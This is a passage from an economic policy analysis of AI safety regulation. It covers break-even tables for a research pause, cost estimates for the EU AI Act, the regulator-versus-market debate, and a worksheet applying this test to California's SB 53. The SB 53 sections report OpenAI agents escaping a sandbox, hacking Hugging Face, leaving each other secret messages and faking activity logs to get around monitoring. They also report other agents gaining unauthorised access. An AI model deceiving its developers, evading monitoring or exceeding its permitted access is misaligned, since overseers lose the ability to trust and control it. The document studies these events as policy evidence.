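| None | 75% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% |

At first, each 1 percent of services given up lowers risk by about 2 points. Between the last two rows of the middle column, it lowers risk by less than 0.2 points. A regulator should therefore do the break-even calculation for each further step as well as for the whole package.

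If AI services were worth $1 trillion a year to customers, 2.1 months of them would be worth $175 billion. In Gan's version with a 25 percent starting risk, giving up those months lowers the risk by 11 percentage points. That would be worthwhile if the catastrophe did at least $1.6 trillion of harm, equivalent to about 120,000 deaths. Gan's catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI, which would presumably be far worse. If safety research were a hundred times less effective, the threshold would be 12 million deaths.

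Gan says that these are not estimates of real probabilities. The model's assumption about how effective safety research is comes from a judgement by the AI Futures Project that stronger safety requirements could lower a 75 percent risk to 40 percent. Gan interprets this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. Someone who doubts that judgement has no reason to believe the table. The model is more useful for comparing ways to spend a given budget than for deciding how large the budget should be.

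### What the EU expected its AI Act to cost

The EU's AI Act is the best-documented case of officials estimating the cost of an AI rule. It puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide who gets into a school. The European Commission assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop and that compliance would add 4 to 5 percent. It expected companies to invest up to €65 billion in AI in 2025, and guessed that 5 to 15 percent of systems would count as high-risk. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) puts the cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, plus 2 to 5 percent of investment in high-risk AI for checking that systems comply.

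Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, gives a very different figure. It puts the Act's cost at €10.9 billion a year by 2025, and at up to €400,000 for a small company with one high-risk product.

CEPS, a Brussels research institute, had led the study behind the Commission's numbers. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS accused Mueller of applying a 17 percent cost to all AI spending. That percentage was meant only for high-risk systems at companies that did none of the required work already. Applying each set of assumptions to €65 billion of investment shows where the gap comes from.

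| Assumptions | Share of AI covered | Added cost | Cost in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, low | 5% | 4% | €130 million |
| Commission, high | 15% | 5% | €490 million |
| CEPS's share, with no work done already | 10% | 17% | €1.1 billion |
| Mueller | 100% | 17% | €11 billion |

Mueller's total was clearly too high, because the Act doesn't put these duties on all AI. But the Commission guessed what share of AI they would cover before legislators had settled the list of high-risk uses. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, pointed out that, according to the supporting study itself, the true share was unknown.

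The other dispute was about the baseline. Makers of high-risk systems need a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures for controlling how they build and check a product. CEPS estimated that creating one from scratch costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out because most companies making AI already had such a system, and said that including it would be "misleading". Even if that is true of most companies, a start-up without a system would pay more for one than the average AI system costs to develop. An accurate average across companies may not show this cost, which could keep small companies out of the market.

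The Commission's own reviewers had similar doubts about the assessment. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) records that the board rejected the first draft, partly because it didn't make the costs clear. The board approved the second draft but said it still did not clearly justify its cost figures or give their sources. The draft listed the main benefits, including fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights, as "not quantifiable". The Commission could still have calculated a break-even figure. At an illustrative €5 million a life, a law costing €500 million a year would have to prevent 100 deaths annually, or equally serious harm of other kinds, and legislators could have debated whether that was likely.

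Later estimates are mostly higher. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* reports a DIGITALEUROPE estimate of €3.3 billion a year. DIGITALEUROPE represents the technology industry and wanted the Act postponed. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that following the Act's technical standards will cost small companies about €200,000 a year or more.

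The European Commission expected its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to simplify the Act, to save €297 million to €433 million. That is close to its original upper estimate for the cost of the whole law, which suggests that the original estimate was too low, although the two figures may not cover the same years or organisations. The Commission did no full impact assessment of these changes, which it called technical. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can yet compare these forecasts with what companies spend.

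## Checking whether a regulator would do better than the market

The break-even tables were based on the assumption that an authority could remove half or a tenth of a risk. How much of a risk a real authority can remove depends on its staff, its speed and the pressures on it. Evidence that a market has failed is not enough to decide whether to regulate, because the regulator may fail too.

The classic warning against comparing a real market with an ideal government is the economist Harold Demsetz's *Information and Efficiency* (1969), which calls this the "nirvana approach". Demsetz was responding to an argument much like the one about safety research. Kenneth Arrow had written in 1962 that private firms would invest too little in invention, and concluded that government or some other body that doesn't seek profit should pay for it. Demsetz replied that studying only the firms cannot show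 whether government would do better. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), which is sympathetic to Demsetz, likens Arrow to a skating judge who watches one contestant and gives the prize to the other.

Demsetz also accused Arrow of ignoring the cost of improvement. A mining company leaves some iron ore in the ground because digging it up would cost more than the ore is worth, and this isn't considered a market failure. Similarly, a developer in an efficient market would skip three more weeks of safety testing if they would cost more than they save. Demsetz also objected to blaming markets for human traits that officials share, such as a dislike of risk.

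Demsetz's argument allows economists to use an ideal as a benchmark, provided that they compare every realistic option with it. The Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) points out that the argument doesn't imply that government policies usually backfire. Supporters of markets can easily break the rule too. Cole (2013), in *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, notes that a 1967 article by Demsetz dwelt on the cost of managing shared resources by agreement but never estimated the cost of turning them into private property.

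For an AI rule, the comparison raises four questions:

- Does the regulator know something that the market doesn't?
- Can it act before the technology changes?
- Whose interests shape its rules?
- Will the activity move somewhere the rules don't reach?

### How often agencies document the problem

Officials in the United States are supposed to identify the failure a major rule is meant to fix before they write the rule. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University checked whether they do, in a project called the Regulatory Report Card. *Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Ellig 2016) reports the results for all 130 rules proposed by executive agencies between 2008 and 2013 that had large economic effects and required or banned some activity. Two trained readers scored the agency's analysis of each rule from 0 (no useful content) to 5 (complete, with some best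 practice).

| Part of the analysis | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The problem and its cause | 2.2 |
| Alternatives | 2.7 |
| Benefits | 3.2 |
| Costs | 2.6 |

The agencies did worst at analyzing the problem each rule was meant to solve. For 42 percent of the rules, they gave a reasonably thorough account of a market failure or similar problem, and for 13 percent they gave reasonably thorough evidence that their theory of the problem was correct. For 48 percent, they offered no significant evidence of the problem's existence, size or cause. Of the 108 rules scored on whether the agency planned to measure the results, only one had a reasonably complete plan.

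One example is a rule on inspecting catfish plants. The Department of Agriculture's own risk assessment found a single salmonella outbreak in 20 years that catfish might have caused. The department still predicted that inspections would prevent more illnesses than anyone had ever linked to catfish, because it assumed that catfish carry salmonella as often as chickens do. But Congress had ordered the rule, so the department was not solely at fault.

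The scores rate agencies' documents, so a market failure can be real even if it scores badly. Mercatus also generally favours lighter regulation, although tests found that different readers gave similar scores. Robinson, who has worked on such analyses for over 40 years, offers several possible reasons for low scores in *Guidance Is Not Enough* (2025). She says it is unclear whether agencies ignore the requirements because they lack data, time or money, because they disagree with them, or because they fear undermining a policy the administration wants. More analysts would help agencies that lack resources but would do little to reduce that fear. For 59 percent of the rules, agencies didn't explain how the analysis had affected any decision. This may reflect indifference or legal caution, since Ellig notes that an agency that relies on its analysis gives opponents something to attack in court.

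### Winston's review of past remedies

The Report Card covers what agencies wrote before acting. In *Government Failure versus Market Failure*, Winston (2006) reviewed published research on what happened after the United States adopted policies meant to correct market failures. He searched for successes as well as failures and found few successes. He concluded that government failure costs the country hundreds of billions of dollars a year, perhaps considerably more than market failure does.

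The yearly losses that Winston's summary gives in dollars add up to between $66 billion and $82 billion, but they all come from farm supports, trade barriers, roads, airports and public transport, so the total is weak evidence about safety rules. Winston also acknowledges a possible bias, since academics tend to be critics and may prefer to publish bad news about government.

Winston's verdict depends on the type of market failure, which makes it more useful for assessing AI regulation. Winston accepts that externalities such as pollution do large harm and that government could reduce it, and mainly criticises the use of detailed rules where taxes or tradable permits would have cost less. A similar tax on AI risk would be harder to set, because nobody can measure the chance of a disaster the way they can measure smoke.

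Winston finds few information problems for government to correct, but some of the evidence is more mixed. Makers of low-fat salad dressing disclosed the fat content voluntarily before a 1990 law required nutrition labels. The law made the other makers disclose it too, and some customers then switched away from the fattier brands. That is roughly what one would expect if voluntary disclosure had stopped partway, as it seems to have among AI developers. Winston thinks advertising could have achieved the same result. The book also lists credit ratings among the ways markets inform buyers. Two years after it was published, the rating agencies' mistakes helped cause a financial crisis, though Winston had complained that regulators kept competitors out of that business.

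Winston describes another effect that analysts of AI rules could miss. A 1975 study by Sam Peltzman found that drivers responded to mandatory seat belts and other safety features by taking more risks, which cancelled the safety gain. Later researchers disputed the size of this effect, but few doubted it existed. Users who trust a government's approval of an AI agent might likewise check its work less often.

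### What government testers know

Governments now employ people who test frontier models. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute said it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. OpenAI spent roughly 200 times that budget on research and development that year, and in November 2026 Anthropic moved a group about the size of the institute's technical team to projects such as alignment.

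A small team can still find what a developer has missed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the institute's American counterpart, had found two previously unknown security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Governments also hold classified weapons knowledge that no private tester can buy.

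This is good evidence for government testing and weaker evidence for giving a regulator the power to block releases. OpenAI chose to give the testers access and wanted to fix what they found. A developer might be less open with an agency that could use the results to stop a product, so an approval authority would need a legal right to see the model and the developer's own tests. To measure what official testers add, an investigator could count the serious flaws they find that neither the developer nor private testers had already reported.

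### Whether a regulator can keep up

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and lawmakers then had to add rules for general-purpose models. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The EU has since postponed them until December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal, or until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

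The Commission explained the delay by saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Lobbying may have been the cause instead, because the technology industry had asked for a postponement. If late standards were the cause, we would expect the EU to leave alone the duties that don't depend on them and to apply the postponed duties later without changing them. If lobbying was the cause, we would expect the duties to be weakened as well as delayed. The evidence so far partly supports the Commission's explanation, because the separate duties for general-purpose models, which rely on a code of practice instead of formal standards, began on time in August 2025. Those duties matter most to frontier developers, so the postponement is better evidence about slow standard-setting than about frontier regulation as a whole.

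If a regulator must approve every AI model before release, its speed affects all of them. The nearest precedent in Winston's review is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new medicines. Researchers estimated that its delays in the 1970s and 1980s cost patients the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. A 1992 law then charged drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers and set a six-month target for reviewing the most novel drugs. Reviews became faster, and the FDA approved 259 new compounds in the next eight years, up from 170 in the eight years to 1992. An agency's speed therefore depends partly on its funding, but six months would still be a long time for AI developers in close competition.

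Nobody had measured how many lives the FDA saved by keeping harmful drugs off the market. Winston concludes that the remaining costs of review cannot be justified until someone does, but the lack of a measurement is equally a reason not to condemn those costs. It would be similarly difficult to judge an AI authority, since a disaster it prevented would leave no record.

### Whose interests shape the rule

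Companies' motives for backing rules are only part of this question, because officials have motives too. Cooper and Kovacic (2012), in *Behavioral economics*, who wrote partly from experience at the Federal Trade Commission, model a regulator who cares about the public's long-run interest but also about the politicians who control budgets and promotions. The regulator chooses

policy = (w × best policy + (1 − w) × k × politicians' policy) ÷ (w + (1 − w) × k)

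where w is the weight the regulator gives to the public's long-run interest and k is the politicians' power to reward or punish.

Suppose the best waiting period before a developer uses a new model for further research is 30 days, but politicians want 90 after a frightening accident. If w is 0.5, the regulator chooses 60 days when k is 1 and 75 when k is 3. Cooper and Kovacic have in mind politicians who want visible action, but the formula also works for politicians who want no waiting period. The regulator then chooses 15 days when k is 1 and 7.5 when k is 3. American agencies currently face pressure in that direction from Executive Order 14192, which sets a ten-for-one target.

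Officials can also make honest mistakes. They may overreact to a recent scare, and the first thing they read about an issue is often a memo from staff who want to act. If supporters justify an AI rule by arguing that developers are overconfident, they have to explain why officials would judge better. Cooper and Kovacic suggest outside reviews of policy and rewards for results instead of activity. They assume that officials' biases favour short-term policies, and concede that this assumption risks making the argument circular.

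A regulator can enforce an even-handed rule unevenly. Winston cites research finding that workplace safety enforcement cost large and unionised firms much less than small and non-union ones. An investigator could look for the same pattern in AI by comparing how often an authority inspects each developer, and what each inspection costs, with how dangerous that developer's models are.

### Whether the activity would move

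If harm crosses borders, developers can cancel a rule's benefit by moving their work abroad. Suppose the yearly risk of disaster is 1 percent, with 0.8 percentage points coming from domestic developers and 0.2 from foreign ones. A rule halves the risk from domestic work that stays in the country, but work that moves abroad becomes twice as dangerous because nobody oversees it.

| Share of domestic work that moves | Risk at home | Risk abroad | Total yearly risk |
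|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| A quarter | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Half | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

With these numbers, the rule makes the world less safe if more than a third of the work leaves.

How much AI development a rule would drive abroad depends on what triggers it. A developer can escape a rule on training by training elsewhere. The EU's AI Act applies to models sold in the EU wherever they were trained, so a developer can avoid it only by giving up European customers. Meta did something like this in April 2025, when its Llama 4 licence withheld rights to the models from people and companies based in the EU, though Europeans could still use products that others built with them. This is weak evidence about how developers respond to safety rules, because Meta's earlier complaints about Europe were largely about data protection law.

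Users can get out of a regulator's reach more easily than developers can. After Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT in spring 2023, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italians used tools for bypassing internet blocks more. Programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered.

People can also switch products without crossing a border. Williams and Ellig, in *Regulatory Oversight*, give the example of airport security after September 11, 2001, which led some travellers to drive instead, at greater risk of dying. Identity checks on closed AI models could similarly send some users to open ones that nobody monitors.

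The International Center for Law & Economics wants agencies to include an AI rule's effects on new companies, competition and American competitiveness in their cost-benefit analyses. Such an estimate would be more useful if it also covered any risk that moves elsewhere when AI activity does. To check the estimate later, an investigator could record where developers train and first release their models before and after a rule begins, and compare developers that the rule covers with those just below its threshold.

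### Starting from political failure

Some critics object to starting official review with market failure. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Plan needs a regulatory plan* calls that approach outdated because it presumes that regulation is legitimate once officials find a deficiency in a private market. The institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, sees the deeper problem as political failure, in which government action benefits a few people, spreads the cost over many and has unintended effects. It wants an Office of Political Failure Analysis to help Congress. Crews (2023), in *OMB's Problematic Circular A-4 Rewrite*, had already asked the White House budget office to "grapple with political failure".

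Williams and Ellig have a point when they say that the usual categories of market failure are so broad that almost any market fits one of them. They argue that an agency should therefore also show that the failure is significant, that the market won't soon correct it and that government can. Agencies are already supposed to show much of this under Circular A-4, so the criticism applies more to what agencies do than to their instructions.

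But a presumption against regulation needs evidence as much as a presumption for it. Almost any government also fits the description of political failure. Cole warns that people who look at one institution at a time keep switching between the two, calling for government remedies when markets fail and for markets again when those remedies fail. Comparing the expected cost of the remedy with the observed cost of the problem avoids this.

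A recent White House estimate shows how the reversed presumption can mislead. *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026) calculates that repealing the rules issued under President Biden would add 0.29 percentage points a year to economic growth for 20 years. It assumes that those rules bring no market benefits, though it says in a footnote that this assumption is "surely violated in practice". An analysis that counted an AI rule's benefits but not its costs would be no worse.

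Leaving AI to the market wouldn't keep politics out either. Hanser (2008), in *The Politics of Competition*, reviews essays arguing that deregulation usually replaces one set of rules with another. He notes that federal communications rules grew by about 600 pages between 1983 and 2007, while politicians were praising deregulation. If lawmakers left AI harms to the courts, they would still have to decide who is liable and for what, and developers would lobby over those decisions.

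Political failure may also lead to too little AI regulation. In the institute's account, a few people gain from a rule and many pay for it. A safety rule for frontier developers would reverse this pattern, because a few rich companies would bear most of the direct cost and the benefits would be spread thinly across the public. The theory then predicts weak or late rules, unless some developers can use them against their rivals. An investigator could check whether limits on the large developers' own work disappear from later drafts of a rule, and whether those developers asked for the change.

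## The whole test applied to California's frontier AI law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report certain accidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill also written by State Senator Scott Wiener. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, so there is nearly a year of evidence about it.

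### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer. Most of the law's duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

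Those duties concern catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
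- escape the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage. The Department of Transportation values a life at $14.2 million, which puts 50 deaths at $710 million, so the two thresholds are roughly similar.

| Duty | Who has it | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, review it yearly, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days |
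| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Publish basic facts with each new model; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part |
| Internal use | Large developers | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, normally every three months |
| Incidents | All frontier developers | Report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
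| Honesty | All frontier developers | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk |

Nothing in the law sets a level of safety that a model has to reach.

The law's new whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish or silence them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. Engineers on other teams have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

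Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident faces no fine under it.

### Its legal standing in late 2026

SB 53 is in force, but one clause makes it yield to any federal law that overrides it. No comprehensive federal AI law existed in September, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In December, White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* still described Congress as seemingly unable to compromise.

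Two drafts in Congress would override state AI laws such as California's. A bipartisan House draft would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senate negotiators are working on a version that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

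The Trump administration is also challenging state AI laws in court. The Department of Justice set up a team for this purpose in January (*Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). The law firm Proskauer says the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the president's executive order targeted Colorado, not California. But *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists California's laws among the team's targets.

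New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they are, which would give the three states national influence.

### Which failures its authors claimed

In the law's findings, legislators explain why they acted. Their main complaint is about information, though the findings never use the term "market failure." They accept that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but say that not all developers report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

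The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained more of the reasoning in its final analysis, which draws on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Newsom commissioned that report from a group of experts after vetoing SB 1047. The experts argued that AI developers know the most about their models' risks, and compared them with tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer.

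This claim is mostly about what governments know, not what buyers know. The committee comes closer to a claim about buyers when it notes that developers' safety documents vary widely, which can make some models look safer than they are. Neither point alone would meet the requirements of federal Circular A-4.

The analysis contains two other market-failure arguments. The first is that academic researchers lack the computing power to study frontier models, so the bill includes plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The second is about competition and comes from Anthropic, which wrote in support of the bill that without it, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

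Nobody in these documents directly argues that developers avoid paying for the harm their models cause. The findings list biological attacks and hacking, which would mostly hurt outsiders, and according to them safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care". SB 1047 had gone further. Its penalties for causing death, injury or property damage were up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for repeat offences.

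| Failure | Provision that answers it | What the law leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Officials know less than developers | Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower protection | Most dangerous events that hurt nobody |
| Buyers can't judge safety | Frameworks and transparency reports | Developers choose their own tests, so buyers can't easily compare models |
| Safety research is under-supplied | CalCompute | The plan needs state funding to start, and the law pays for no other research |
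| Competition makes developers cut safety | Large developers must follow their published frameworks | They can weaken a framework if they explain why, and nothing limits their speed |
| Developers escape the cost of harm | Fines of up to $1 million | Victims get no new right to compensation and depend on existing law |

### What legislators removed

SB 53 became weaker on its way through the legislature, as the theory of political failure predicts. To answer opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly committee, legislators:

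- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million;
- took contractors, such as outside testers, out of the whistleblower protections;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that do actual harm.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. But large developers were divided over the bill, which Anthropic supported and trade groups fought. The trade groups also argued that the law should cover every dangerous model, whatever the size of its developer, which would have widened it. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. The governor's experts had made the same point, and the law's findings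 acknowledge that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future.

### What should have changed, and what has

If the disclosure argument is right, the companies that had published least should have published much more after January 2026, while the leaders changed little. Anthropic's letter says that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had already adopted safety frameworks or similar practices, so those frameworks aren't evidence that the law worked. As for the other companies, the Assembly committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the law gives the state no systematic way to check compliance, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

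If Anthropic was right about competition, developers should have stopped weakening their commitments once the law gave them all the same duties. The evidence so far suggests they haven't. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a review in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels. Some of those changes may predate the law.

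The law could encourage vaguer promises, because the state can fine a company for breaking its framework but not for publishing a weaker one with an explanation. To test this, a researcher could compare the wording of frameworks before and after January 2026, using companies outside California's reach or below the revenue threshold as a comparison group.

One event is consistent with companies keeping their promises. In August 2026, OpenAI said that a coming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work until it had stronger security, according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI's safety framework, which predates SB 53, could explain the pause without the law, and so could its agents' hack of another company only weeks earlier.

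Wiener and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws evidently don't think they have dealt with competition. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September they asked the leading developers to agree on an industry-wide safety pact.

### Why the OpenAI hack went unreported

If officials lacked information that developers had, they should have learned of serious events from incident reports before the press covered them. The best test so far is the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21. An official from the Office of Emergency Services later told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

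Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- somebody gets into, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

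The hack injured nobody and did little damage, so only the provision on deception could apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each of its conditions. In July they were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. They thought the incident arguably fell outside the exception for tests, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED reads that exception more broadly, as excluding the whole test, but the statute's wording fits Arnold and Llerena's reading better.

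The evidence of deception has since grown. In August the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings do not settle whether the hack showed a materially higher risk of a catastrophe, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest condition to meet. They object that a developer must answer such questions before it has to report, although reports are meant to help officials answer them.

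Officials would have learned little from a report anyway. A report must give only the date, a short description of the incident, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI could have left out how long it took to notice the attack and whether it had seen warning signs.

Another possible explanation for the lack of information is that OpenAI itself didn't know what had happened, since it was slow to recognise its own agents. A duty to report does little until the developer knows what happened. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, so it knew something well before the attack. The 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, which gives a careless developer little reason to look for one. Requiring developers to monitor their agents and keep logs would address this better than a stricter deadline.

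The hack wasn't the only incident that fell outside SB 53. Mission Local also lists later disclosures of unauthorised access by agents at Anthropic and Meta, and a report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. There may be others that companies have chosen not to disclose.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the hack, and California sued OpenAI in November. To win a penalty under SB 53 itself, the state would have to show that OpenAI failed to file a required document or report, made a misleading statement, or violated its own framework.

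From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly totals of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. If the total is close to zero in a year with several publicly known escapes, the threshold is too high for officials to learn what is happening.

### The break-even sum

Nobody has published a good estimate of what SB 53 costs developers. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version estimated the state Department of Justice's costs at the low millions of dollars a year. If the law costs developers and the state $20 million a year in total, dividing that by the harm in dollars gives the reduction in yearly risk at which the law would break even.

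| Harm | Needed fall in yearly risk (percentage points) | Equivalent to preventing one every |
|---|---|---|
| $710 million (50 deaths) | 2.8 | 36 years |
| $1 billion | 2 | 50 years |
| $1.3 trillion (about 92,000 deaths) | 0.0015 | 65,000 years |

The test is hard to pass for disasters just above the law's threshold. If a $1 billion disaster has a 1 percent chance each year, the law costs more than it saves even if it removes the whole risk. If the chance is 10 percent, the law has to prevent one such disaster in five to pay for itself. The test is easy to pass for a $1.3 trillion disaster, provided the law reduces the risk at all.

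Disclosure reduces risk only if it reveals a danger, somebody acts on it and the action works. Suppose a $1.3 trillion disaster has a 0.5 percent chance of happening each year, reports reveal the danger in 10 percent of cases, someone acts on 20 percent of those reports, and the action works half the time:

0.5% × 10% × 20% × 50% = 0.005%

That would be worth $65 million a year, more than three times the cost. If reports revealed the danger in only 2 percent of cases, the benefit would fall to $13 million, less than the cost. The reporting threshold therefore matters more than modest changes in the cost of compliance.

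The law may also pay for itself by improving later decisions. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) see this as its main purpose in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank. They argue that SB 53 should produce the evidence governments need to avoid acting either too early or too late. Suppose that without better evidence, a government might adopt a useless rule costing $5 billion a year. Lowering the yearly chance of that mistake by 0.4 percentage points would be worth $20 million. Several of the report's writers had a part in the policy or have since joined organisations it affects, including Anthropic and the Office of Emergency Services, so they aren't neutral judges of it.

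### Voluntary publication and prior approval

Voluntary publication is the obvious milder option, and it would cost almost nothing extra. The leading developers already published their frameworks voluntarily, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack without a legal duty to do so. But voluntary disclosure also let OpenAI set the terms for METR and Redwood Research, which could examine only 18 days and agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

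SB 53 adds penalties for misleading statements, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to follow published plans. These are worth having if companies would otherwise break or quietly drop their promises. Whether they are worth $20 million a year depends on enforcement, which the state has barely tested.

If prior approval costs $5 billion a year, as assumed earlier, replacing SB 53 with it would add $4.98 billion in yearly costs. To justify that cost, it would have to lower the yearly risk of a $1.3 trillion disaster by 0.38 percentage points more than SB 53 does. Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face hack, because OpenAI was still testing one of the models inside the company. To prevent it, a regulator would have needed control over training or internal testing.

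SB 1047 lay between the two. It would have required developers to undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut their models down, and it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Wiener told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the hack. Its duty to take precautions plausibly would have, but nobody knows whether an annual audit would have found the flaw the agents used. Newsom had vetoed the bill partly because it covered only the largest models and could give people a false sense of security.

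California is now moving towards stricter rules. Moses reports that one new law sets up voluntary audits by state-approved bodies, and that Newsom asked officials in September for recommendations on mandatory verification and wider incident reporting. Legislators introduced several more bills on December 7. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that AB 1 would strengthen SB 53, while SB 27 would limit the computing power developers can use for AI research and make them wait before using new models in that research. A separate break-even calculation for each bill would be more useful than one for the package, because wider reporting might cost a few million dollars a year while limits on research could cost billions.

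### A worksheet for testing an AI rule

The questions apply to any AI safety rule. The answers are for SB 53 as of early December 2026.

| Question | Answer for SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Whose decision should the rule change, and compared with what? | What large developers disclose about catastrophic risk, compared with officials learning of dangers in time to act |
| Which market failure do supporters claim? | Mainly that officials and the public know less than developers; Anthropic adds competition |
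| What else should be true if they are right? | Secretive companies publish more, officials hear of incidents before the press, and developers stop weakening promises |
| Which rival explanation matters most? | Developers may not know the dangers either, which calls for monitoring and research |
| What has happened? | The best-known incident fell outside the reporting rules, four developers have weakened promises, and compliance is unclear |
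| Which failures does the rule leave alone? | Most third-party harm, the speed of the race and, without state funding, the shortage of research |
| Would a milder remedy be enough? | Voluntary publication gave similar frameworks from the leaders, but without penalties or whistleblower protection |
| What does the rule cost beyond what companies would do anyway? | Unknown; assume $20 million a year |
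| How much risk must it remove? | 2 percentage points a year for a $1 billion disaster, or 0.0015 for a $1.3 trillion one |
| Would a stricter rule be worth its extra cost? | Prior approval would have to remove a further 0.38 points of the yearly risk of a $1.3 trillion disaster |
| Can the regulator do its part? | Doubtful without audits, wider incident reports and power to investigate |
| Could the danger move out of reach? | Yes, to capable developers with less than $500 million in revenue |
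| Could another law displace it? | Yes, if Congress overrides state AI laws or a court strikes it down |
| What evidence should change the answer? | The first official incident totals in 2027, any penalty for breaking a framework, and changes in what frameworks promise |
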